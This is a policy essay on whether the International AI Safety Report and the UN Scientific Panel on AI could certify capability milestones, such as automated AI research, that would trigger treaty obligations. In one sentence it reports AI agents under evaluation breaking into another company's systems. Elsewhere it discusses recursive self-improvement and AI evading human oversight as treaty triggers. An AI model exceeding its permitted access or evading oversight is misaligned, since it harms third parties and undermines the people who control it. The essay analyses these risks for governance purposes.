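# International scientific panels as certifiers of AI capability milestones

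## The two bodies and what certifying an AI milestone would involve

In some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence, obligations such as a pause in training new models would begin only once AI had reached a stated level of ability. The condition that brings the obligations into force is called the trigger. One possible trigger is a capability milestone, which is a stated level of AI ability or a stated share of some kind of work that AI does. Governments that disagree about how fast AI is moving can sign the same agreement, because those who expect slow progress think they are promising very little. But somebody must later rule on whether AI has reached the milestone, when the parties have a great deal at stake.

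Two international groups of experts look like candidates for that job. One writes the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Both review evidence for governments, and neither belongs to an AI company, but it is much less clear that this equips them to decide whether a treaty condition has been met.

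Most treaty proposals avoid the difficulty by choosing a trigger that can be counted. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed proposals from 2023 onwards and found that most rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The suggested thresholds for regulation range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, but all use the same measure. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so a compute threshold becomes outdated, and some proposals would have officials revise it every year or even every couple of months. A capability milestone does not become outdated in this way, but it cannot be measured directly. The campaign group PauseAI included "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4" in its threshold and conceded that this part might be hard to enforce.

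### Why AI research automation is the milestone people propose

AI research automation means AI systems doing the AI research and development that people did before. It matters more than the automation of, say, accountancy because of a feedback loop, which Anthropic, a frontier developer (one of the companies that train the most capable AI), describes in *When AI builds itself*. If AI systems could design and train their own successors (recursive self-improvement), the supply of computing power would set the pace of progress, and human researchers would mostly check the results. Small faults in a model's goals could compound with each generation. The same skills would probably carry over to the rest of science. A government that wants to act before other dangerous abilities arrive therefore has a reason to watch this one first.

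Anthropic raises a serious objection to its own view: the work people still do, choosing which problems to pursue and which results to trust, may be the part that matters. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives a rough idea of the effect's size. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole process speeds up by at most 1/(1 − *p*). That is about a doubling at *p* = 0.51, a bare majority, and a twentyfold speedup at 0.95. A trigger set at "most" research could therefore take effect long before anything like a runaway loop. A cautious drafter may want that, but should know it. Anthropic replies that even if its models lack good research judgment, each of its researchers would be steering far more work than before.

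The idea has since moved from analysis towards law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for American legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Anthropic has also adopted a small triggered rule. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. A pause agreed between countries would require more. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". People have given a good deal of thought to the triggers but rather little to who would adjudicate.

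### The Safety Report and the UN Panel

The UN Panel dates from 2025, but the governments at the Bletchley summit launched the Safety Report in 2023. According to the encyclopaedia article *International AI Safety Report*, 96 experts published its first full edition on 29 January 2025, and a shorter "Key Update" followed that October. The second edition came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts, and was chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) states that 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but that the experts had full discretion over the content. It describes the series as mandated by the nations at Bletchley. In *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*,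 IISD, a sustainable-development institute that follows UN negotiations, instead says that the UK government commissioned the report and that its secretariat sits inside the UK AI Security Institute. The two accounts are compatible, but a government that disliked a finding would surely prefer to emphasise the UK's role.

The UN Panel has a more formal origin. UN member states promised it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly established it through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats, and no nationality may hold more than two. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, for a term that runs to 11 February 2029, as IISD reported in *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. In March the members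 elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The Panel must give the UN an annual report and may add thematic briefs on subjects it chooses, all outside the military domain. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its first brief, released on 21 September, covered an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Because Bengio is at the head of both bodies, matching findings from the two would not be fully independent.

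Both bodies are usually compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. Each of its main reports includes a short Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

### One clause and three different jobs

Suppose a treaty's obligations began "when AI carries out most AI research at any company". This wording is about as precise as much of the public discussion. Three kinds of expert work could be relevant to such a clause.

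An assessment reviews existing evidence and reports what researchers know, dispute and do not know. An assessor of the clause might write that AI produces most of the code at several companies, that estimates of its effect on research speed vary widely, and that the trend is upward. The UN Panel's brief on the OpenAI incident is an assessment. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), separates what the incident shows from what might happen later, and does not predict a severe loss of control. Readers of an assessment may understand the evidence much better and still disagree about whether the clause applies.

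Verification means checking a party's claims or compliance through inspection, testing or access to records. If a company declared that AI did 40% of its research, verifiers would go through its logs, interview its staff and say whether the figure was accurate. They would not need a view on what the treaty meant by "research", as long as the company had used the agreed definition.

Certification is an authoritative yes-or-no finding on whether a defined threshold has been crossed. The certifier of the clause would have to announce that the condition was met on a particular day, and companies would then have to change what they were doing. Safety researchers also use the word to mean a guarantee that a system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has said tests of AI models cannot yet provide that guarantee. A milestone certifier would make a claim about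 ability or use rather than safety, but would rely on many of the same immature tests.

The clause's first problem is that "research" is ambiguous. Anthropic divides frontier model development into engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, choosing the next idea). By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that entered Anthropic's codebase. The clause was in force by then if writing code counts as AI research, but not if only choosing goals counts, because Anthropic reported large gaps between Claude and its staff in that kind of judgment.

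Some cases fall in between. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. Reasonable certifiers could disagree about whether AI carried out that research, and the treaty's drafters would have given them no guidance.

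The word "most" is more ambiguous than it looks, because AI adds work as well as replacing it. Suppose a laboratory's staff used to run 100 experiments a month. AI agents take over 30 of those and also run 200 more that nobody would have had time for. AI now runs 230 of the 300 experiments, or 77%, so the clause applies. But if only the work that people did before counts, AI has taken over just 30%, and the clause does not apply. AI already does this kind of extra work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of software error at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

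"Any company" includes a five-person start-up that leaves nearly everything to AI agents, so an unimportant firm could trigger obligations for the whole world. The term also excludes government laboratories and universities. A drafter could fix both faults quickly, but only by deciding which organisations matter, and states would fight over that list.

A certifier would depend on AI companies for data, since they hold nearly all of it. Some of that data is opinion. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Outsiders can get access to company data, but with conditions. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, had extensive access to non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic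 in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. A certifier in METR's position would be asking governments to accept a burdensome ruling without seeing the reasons for it. Even with access, both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite unsure how to interpret much of what they had seen.

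The date is no easier to fix, as a real case shows. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 5 November 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic issued the technical documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a stock-market filing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) compares the two company statements in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and points out that both can be true, because one concerns a single model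 and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

That is fair, but a treaty needs one date. The disputed interval, from 15 July to 10 November, is 118 days. Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks models can reliably complete doubles roughly every four months, so the interval covers about one doubling. The invented clause would also rule out Anthropic's way of deciding, because "carries out" is in the present tense and a forecast would not satisfy it.

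### Six tests for a certifier

These gaps suggest what certification would require of the treaty and of the body that rules on it. Failure to meet any one of these requirements could make the ruling fail.

1. A defined threshold. Without one, the certifier would be deciding what the parties had agreed to, and the losing side would say so.
2. A mandate. The parties must have given the body authority to issue a binding yes or no, or its finding is one more expert opinion. The UN Panel describes itself as "not a regulatory body", and the wording of its founding resolution matters a good deal here.
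3. Access to evidence. The facts that would settle the clause sit inside a few companies, and public benchmarks show what models can do in tests but not how much of a laboratory's work they have taken over. How far outsiders could measure that share at all is a hard problem in its own right.
4. Speed. A ruling has to come while the obligations can still do some good. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between one annual report and the next.
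5. Independence. The certifier should neither gain nor lose by the answer. A company that rules on its own milestone, as Anthropic did in the middle of a stock-market listing, cannot pass this test however honest its staff are.
6. Acceptance by the states to be bound. A government that rejects the certifier will reject the ruling, and no court or police force stands ready to make it comply.

The fourth test runs into the evidence dilemma, in which evidence clear enough to act on may arrive too late for the action to work. The UN Panel raised this problem with governments in its preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A certifier cannot avoid the dilemma, because a body that waits for near-certainty will tend to rule late, and one that rules early will sometimes impose heavy burdens by mistake. The drafters would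 therefore do well to write the required level of confidence into the clause itself.

A panel's independence is also in tension with its acceptance by governments. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments want scientific assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. This tension would be greater for a certifier than for an assessor, because an assessment can record a disagreement and leave both sides fairly content, while a yes-or-no ruling rejects one side's position.

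## Proposals for triggered agreements and theories of scientific authority

The main proposals for AI agreements let government agencies, a new inspectorate or the signatory states decide whether a capability milestone has been reached. In these plans, scientific panels only advise. Research on how science influences governments partly supports that choice, but less than one might expect.

### Who would rule under the existing proposals

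After reviewing other people's drafts, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty of their own. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would periodically examine any model whose training compute exceeded a set threshold, starting while it was still in development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to pause its development. The institutes would also set and revise the compute threshold, choose how to calculate it, and decide which risks were unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the Safety Report and the UN Panel separately, as ways of building scientific consensus.

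This treaty contains a capability trigger but does not define it. Researchers' lists of dangerous capabilities include AI development, so an institute could decide that automated AI research was an unacceptable risk. The treaty leaves the institute to judge how much automation is too much. The most thorough tests also need security clearance and access to a model's internals, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. Scholefield and colleagues therefore propose that the institutes recognise each other's results. In practice, an American agency would rule on American companies, and China would have to accept its rulings on trust. When they wrote, China had no official institute, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

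Other drafters give the job to diplomats or inspectors. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose draft treaty Scholefield and colleagues describe, would have the signatory states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a compute threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would certify each country's system of AI regulation, and a country without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. Certifying regulators is much easier than certifying what AI can do. Belfield would prefer to regulate capabilities directly, but points out that governments often learn of them only after a company has trained or released the model. Bengio's reports would inform the summits that coordinate the system.

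Governments came closest to agreeing on capability triggers at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU said they planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. Their examples included helping non-state actors to make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight, but not AI research automation. They noted the interim edition of the Safety Report as an aid to shared understanding, but did not say who would rule on whether a model had crossed a threshold. China attended but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment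 to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Sixteen AI companies had made a more complete promise the day before. Each would publish the point at which it considered a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. According to the UK government, the companies would take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". The promise ties an obligation to a trigger, but each company writes its own trigger and decides when it has been met.

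The ministers' promise does not seem to have produced an agreed threshold. In mid-2026, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, was still proposing that states turn the companies' pledges into shared thresholds. The campaign has more than 300 prominent signatories and asks governments to agree on red lines, meaning outright prohibitions, by the end of 2026. A red line differs from a trigger in that the prohibition applies from the start, but somebody still has to decide whether a developer has crossed it.

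The campaign does not endorse any particular lines. One of its examples would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The wording could forbid any system with that ability, or only self-improvement that nobody has authorised. Under the narrower reading, a company could automate all of its research as long as a person explicitly authorised it.

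The campaign does at least divide the work among three bodies. The UN Panel could publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. An international body modelled on the IAEA could check compliance, perhaps with help from the network of AI safety institutes. The parties would set up a further independent body to oversee the treaty. Presumably this body would rule on whether someone had crossed a red line, although the campaign does not say so.

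### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) builds its account of useful scientific advice from a simple case. When one scientist advises one official, the advice needs salience, meaning that it answers a question the official actually faces, at the right time. If another scientist gives contrary advice, the official must decide whom to believe, so credibility (scientific plausibility and technical adequacy) starts to matter. If a second official with different interests is involved, each will ask whether the process was fair to both of them, so the advice also needs legitimacy. A certifier of AI milestones would face many scientists and many governments from the start, so it would need all three.

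These qualities are judgments that differ from one audience to another. Advice tends to fail if an important audience finds it too weak on any one of them, however strong it is on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, had little effect because the parties to the biodiversity convention did not care much about the questions its experts had asked. The amount of each quality needed depends on the issue and can change over time.

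Attempts to increase the usefulness, credibility or fairness of scientific advice often reduce one of the other two. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but the science may look political. Keeping officials out protects the experts' credibility, but the experts may well end up answering questions that nobody needs answered. Including more countries makes the process fairer but can make it look less scientific.

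The evidence for this comes from case studies, including American water management, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. *Volcano alert level systems*, which applies the same criteria to eruption warnings, puts the number of case studies at more than 30. The group's journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), claims only that efforts to use science are "more likely to be effective" if they raise all three qualities together. Much of the work concerns information that people were free to ignore, such as a drought forecast. Applying it to a body whose findings would impose obligations is an extrapolation, but it seems fairly clear that the three qualities would matter there too.

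A finding that brings a treaty into force is relevant by definition, so salience would stop being a problem, but credibility would become harder to maintain. Few ministers can evaluate evidence about AI research for themselves, and Cash and colleagues find that people in this position rely on proxies, such as who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. A certifier would have almost no record, since AI passes each milestone only once. And if the obligations worked, nobody would see the harm that the ruling had prevented. Governments could partly remedy this by having the certifier rule on several lower milestones first, with small obligations or none, so that they could see how it behaved.

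Legitimacy would also be harder to establish. A state that might have to halt a major industry will want a say in who sits on the body and how it votes. Governments could therefore accept a panel as an assessor but reject it as a certifier, even with the same members and methods, because they would hold a certifier to a higher standard.

### Expert communities and the power of states

*Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opens a journal issue on knowledge and power, focuses more on how experts change what governments want. Haas calls these experts an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share certain values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. When an issue is technical and the consequences of a decision are hard to foresee, officials may not know what is in their country's interest. They turn to the experts, whose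 explanation of the problem helps define that interest. If the experts then win posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can last. On whaling and the ozone layer, such communities framed the problem for negotiators and identified specific policies.

Haas does not think that experts can override power, because how far a state follows them depends heavily on the distribution of power between countries. In one of the issue's studies, John Ikenberry examines the economists behind the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War and finds that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from the "political whirl".

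On this account, experts' influence comes from governments' uncertainty about their own interests, and a trigger clause removes much of that uncertainty. Before a treaty is signed, a government may not know whether it will be ahead or behind in AI when the milestone arrives, or whether it would welcome a pause. By the time of the ruling, it can work out what it would lose if the experts said yes. Experts should therefore have the most influence while the parties are drafting the clause, and the least when ruling on whether the milestone has been reached.

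This suggests doing as much of the scientific work as possible in advance. Luca Righetti, another researcher discussed by Scholefield and colleagues, recommends working backwards from a test result that would clearly persuade policymakers and the public. For biological weapons, the test might be a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon with an AI's help. If the parties to a treaty agreed on a similar test for research automation before anyone knew the result, the certifier would have much less to decide.

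Haas's definition requires members of an epistemic community to agree on how to judge evidence. This is awkward for a certifier because AI researchers probably do not yet agree on that, and many of them regard the testing of AI models as an immature science. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, adds that such communities vary in influence, depending in part on what happens inside them. A panel of 40 that split 22 to 18 over a milestone would presumably have little influence.

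The policy project is also awkward, because experts who agree about what should be done are harder to accept as referees, though they are more persuasive as advocates. Bengio and Ressa, who chair the UN Panel, and Sören Mindermann, the Safety Report's scientific lead, all signed the red-lines call. A government that had just lost a ruling would certainly bring this up, although the signatures do not show that the three would misjudge evidence.

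### The incentive to capture or discredit a certifier

Both theories imply that a body that can trigger obligations would attract more pressure than one that only writes reports. To illustrate how much more with invented numbers, suppose the obligations would cost a country $50 billion, and a campaign to influence the certifier would make a "yes" two percentage points less likely. The campaign would be worth up to $1 billion to that country. If the same experts only wrote an advisory report, and an unwelcome chapter would eventually cost the country $500 million through stricter rules, making that chapter two points less likely would be worth $10 million. A ratio of a hundred to one does not seem far-fetched if the obligation is to stop training new models.

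A country or company that had fallen behind might gain from a pause that held back the leaders, so there would also be pressure for an early "yes". Anyone who wanted a different ruling could try to discredit the certifier instead of controlling it. Capture requires influence over appointments, funding or evidence, which takes time and may come to light, whereas discrediting a body requires only reasonable doubt about its ruling. With a capability milestone, there will usually be some doubt. Cash and colleagues note that opponents of an assessment's implications emphasise uncertainty and disagreement to discredit it.

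This argument describes the incentives convincingly, but it is weaker as a case against ever giving a scientific body the power to trigger an agreement.

Purely advisory bodies come under political pressure too. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) mentions accusations that the IPCC's process has produced overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. It also notes that Ireland's representative dissented from the interim Safety Report because its general tone was "excessively negative". A panel without the power to trigger an agreement would face less pressure, but it would still need protection.

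High stakes can also give states a reason to keep a certifier impartial. If the United States and China each agree to pause when the other does, each needs a certifier that the other cannot influence. Each might accept strict rules on appointments and funding to bind the other. This works best if the parties negotiate the rules while they are still unsure who will be ahead, and it works badly if only one or two of them have anything to lose.

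There is also more to gain from capturing a certifier that has more to decide. Counting training operations takes some judgment about what to include, but finding that AI does "most" research takes much more. The burden of proof matters too. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that their systems are safe, as companies in other high-risk industries must. The equivalent in a triggered agreement would be for obligations to begin on a set date unless developers showed that AI had not reached the milestone. Doubt would then count against those who wanted to avoid the obligations, so they would have little reason to manufacture it. Frontier developers would object strongly, and their governments probably would too.

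### Separating the certifier from the assessors

A natural reply to the capture argument is to leave the assessors' role unchanged and create a separate certifier that draws on their work, roughly as the red-lines campaign proposes. The certifier could have lawyers, inspectors and a treaty mandate. If one side captured it, the assessors could still say publicly that its ruling did not fit the evidence.

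If the certifier had to rule "yes" whenever the Safety Report found that AI did most AI research, anyone who wanted a "no" would put pressure on the people writing that finding, who would in effect control the trigger. A looser link would protect them better, but it would also give the certifier more discretion and so make it a more attractive target for capture.

Access to data is also a problem. Pouget and colleagues warn that competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest can affect what companies choose to share with assessors, and they suggest trusted intermediaries that would filter and anonymise sensitive material. A company has a further reason to withhold data if it expects a certifier to use the data in a ruling against it. The certifier would therefore need its own legal right to evidence, because companies might soon volunteer less to the assessors if the certifier relied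 on those disclosures.

Pouget and colleagues argue for a different separation, between two kinds of assessment. They think no single institution can be fast, rigorous, politically accepted and open to the whole world. They would have the UN run a broad process that reports every few years, with governments taking part as they do in the IPCC. A separate group of independent scientists would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would have little say beyond endorsing the questions. The UN process would build political acceptance for scientific conclusions, and the independent report would provide speed and technical depth. The two groups would cooperate, for instance by sharing advisers, but neither would have to wait for the other or match its findings.

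This would reduce some of the tensions that Cash and colleagues describe, since each body could specialise, but it would not produce a certifier. A certifier needs the speed of the independent scientists and the political acceptance of the UN process in the same ruling, and Pouget and colleagues assign these qualities to separate bodies. They found the combination rare even among possible hosts for the independent report. They rated the network of AI safety institutes weak on global inclusiveness, and the OECD strong on competence but mixed on everything else, including independence. They rated the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, strong on independence and inclusiveness but uncertain on competence for the job.

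They also advised the UN against a purely scientist-led panel, which they thought might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy of government involvement. As a lighter model, they cited the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists assess evidence that governments supply. Governments review the committee's reports but do not approve them. In their view, this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and because the committee avoids safety standards and the technology's economic benefits. A body certifying AI milestones would have neither advantage. The UN nevertheless set up a panel that looks closer to the radiation committee than to the IPCC. There are now two expert-led assessments of AI, but the process that was meant to get governments to accept the science is largely missing.

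## What the founding texts allow each body to do

Governments drafted such a process for the UN Panel but removed it in June 2025. The resolution they adopted that August lets the Panel review research on AI and publish its conclusions. It does not authorize the Panel to rule on whether a treaty condition has been met, although it does not quite forbid such a ruling. The Safety Report has fewer restrictions, mainly because it has no legal foundation that could impose them.

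### The limits in resolution 79/325

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out nearly all of the Panel's remit in one sentence. The Panel is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It does this in one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, which includes thematic briefs as the Panel thinks necessary.

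The words "existing research" are probably the most serious limit on the Panel as a certifier, because evidence inside AI companies is not research until somebody studies it and writes it up. The Assembly gave the Panel no right to demand documents or test models, and nobody has a duty to answer its questions. The Panel may set up working groups and consult outside experts "informally". It could therefore cite METR's published review of Anthropic, but it could not insist on the access that METR had. The phrase "existing research" does leave some room for interpretation, since the Panel's September brief dealt with a recent incident rather than an established literature.

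The "non-prescriptive" requirement is only a limited obstacle to certification. A panel that finds that AI does most of the research at three companies is not recommending anything. Any resulting obligations would come from a treaty that states had agreed to, much as a doctor who certifies a death does not decide who inherits. A government facing heavy obligations could still argue that a finding with automatic consequences is effectively prescriptive, and the resolution would not settle that argument.

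The wording on thematic briefs is ambiguous too. Read literally, "including" makes the briefs part of the annual report, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in its preliminary report that they are additional to that report. The next annual report is due only for a meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*, so any earlier ruling would have to come in a separate brief. Oweke notes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

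The Panel applies its non-military limit fairly strictly. The preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. If a defence laboratory automated its AI research before any company did, the Panel apparently could not report it. A government that wanted to avoid such a finding might even move its most automated research into a military programme.

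The members have good formal protection as UN "experts on mission", a status under which each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But their three-year terms all end on the same day, and the resolution does not mention reappointment or replacement. If a treaty's milestone took ten years to reach, the treaty would depend on about four successive panels, and nobody can know today who will sit on the last one.

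Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so while they serve. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it has no rule on recusal. It allows two members to share an employer. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. The resolution would not stop an employee of a frontier developer from voting on whether that developer had triggered a treaty. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter practice elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, puts its experts' individual declarations in a searchable database.

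The Panel's funding is another weak point. The Assembly provided no new budget, asking the UN Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources". It also encouraged states, foundations and the private sector to make voluntary contributions, provided that these are public. A frontier developer could therefore lawfully help to pay for the Panel. The preliminary report acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report gives no amounts or conditions, and Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, has since reported links between the Panel and funders of the companies it assesses. A donor that disliked a ruling could decline to give again.

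The Assembly can also reconsider the whole arrangement at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, a little over halfway through the members' terms. Under the resolution's last paragraph, it "may" then decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. The resolution has no expiry date, so the Panel presumably carries on if the Assembly does nothing. Still, the parties to a treaty would be relying on a certifier that the whole UN membership, including many governments that had never signed the treaty, could abolish or redesign.

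### What negotiators added and dropped

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and circulated a first text, the zero draft, in March 2025. Under the draft mandate, as quoted in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), the Panel would have assessed AI's "capabilities" as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts, through "timely and adaptive outputs". Neither phrase is in the final text, though both were close to what a certifier of capability milestones would need.

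The deletion may not mean much, since negotiators may just have been shortening the text. *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the June draft as generally less detailed than its predecessors. The Panel assesses capabilities anyway. But a lawyer arguing that the Assembly never meant the Panel to rule on capabilities would surely mention the deletion.

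The later drafts of the United Nations resolution all share its final title, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*. The second revision already contained the "existing research" and "non-prescriptive" wording. The third and fourth revisions changed several other provisions that would matter to a certifier.

| Provision | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 (24 June) | Revision 4 (17 July) | Adopted (26 August) |
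|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Military AI | Mentioned only in describing the Global Digital Compact | Resolution "focuses on" non-military AI | Panel's activities limited to non-military AI | As revision 4 |
| Cap on members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Nominations by states | Given due consideration | Given due consideration | No mention | Given due consideration |
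| Publication of donations | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Future of the mandate | Assembly "shall" review the Panel | Assembly "may" decide on continuation | As revision 3 | As revision 3 |
| Next step on AI governance | A chapter in the 2027 review | A separate UN resolution | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

Revision 3 also restored the phrase "evidence-based", which revision 2 had left out, and added the working groups and informal consultations. The rules on members and donors mostly became stricter as the talks went on, which would help a certifier's independence. The military limit also became stricter, which would narrow what a certifier could look at.

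Chan Valverde (2025), one of the two diplomats leading the talks, sent governments revision 4 as the final draft under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless one of them objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. The adopted text differs from that draft in several places, so presumably at least one government objected. The UN General Assembly later adopted the resolution without a vote.

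The last row of the table offers the least hope of a stronger mandate. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) reports that the plan for a separate resolution on AI governance proved contentious, and that the biggest change after revision 4 was to replace the negotiated declaration with consultations. Governments that would not commit to negotiating a declaration seem unlikely to let a panel bring binding obligations into force, at least in the near future.

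### The dispute over a link to governments

The process that governments removed in June was a "Plenary on AI". CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes it as a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give the Panel input. It would also have elected half of a 20-person committee that appointed the experts. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a similar structure, with a council of 40 states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts.

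The developing countries, Oweke's side in the talks, wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. They largely prevailed, since the Assembly kept only the right to hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year and give its views.

A certifier would probably need some of what each side wanted. A plenary could have agreed on the exact question, approved the voting rules in advance and formally accepted the answer. It could also have delayed the answer or pressured the people giving it. A meeting of a treaty's parties would be better suited to the first three tasks, because only the states that had accepted the obligations would take part.

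The same resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the Panel presents its annual report. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society meet there for up to two days a year. The first session was scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary, but the resolution gives the meeting no power to make decisions. If the Panel announced that AI had reached a milestone, participants could discuss it at the Dialogue, possibly many months later.

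The Panel has no plenary, so only the Panel can write its rules of procedure. At the February 2026 meeting where the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, the UK's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to make the procedures public, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

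By early July they had apparently not done so, and whether they have since is unclear. The preliminary report mentions a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. It claims "a broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues, writing a week after its release, found no explanation of how the Panel decides what to include when members disagree, and asked it to publish the threshold for consensus. A vague standard does little harm in a long survey of AI, because members who dislike one paragraph can still accept the rest. A ruling might be a single sentence, and "broad consensus" would then need a numerical threshold.

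The secretariat is also an awkward compromise. Oweke writes that governments did not want to entrust it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. That office now coordinates it, with staff from other agencies. The Panel's formal independence from its secretariat is fairly strong, since the UN does not review or approve its findings and the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content. Tucker and colleagues would still like a firewall, because the office has its own policy mandate. The bigger problem for certification is that the secretariat exists to organise meetings, raise funds and help with reports, and has no inspectors.

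### The Safety Report's looser terms

The Safety Report is based only on the Bletchley mandate and the UK's commission, not on a treaty or UN resolution. No text comparable to resolution 79/325 limits its writers to existing research or bars them from covering military AI, although in practice they too review published science.

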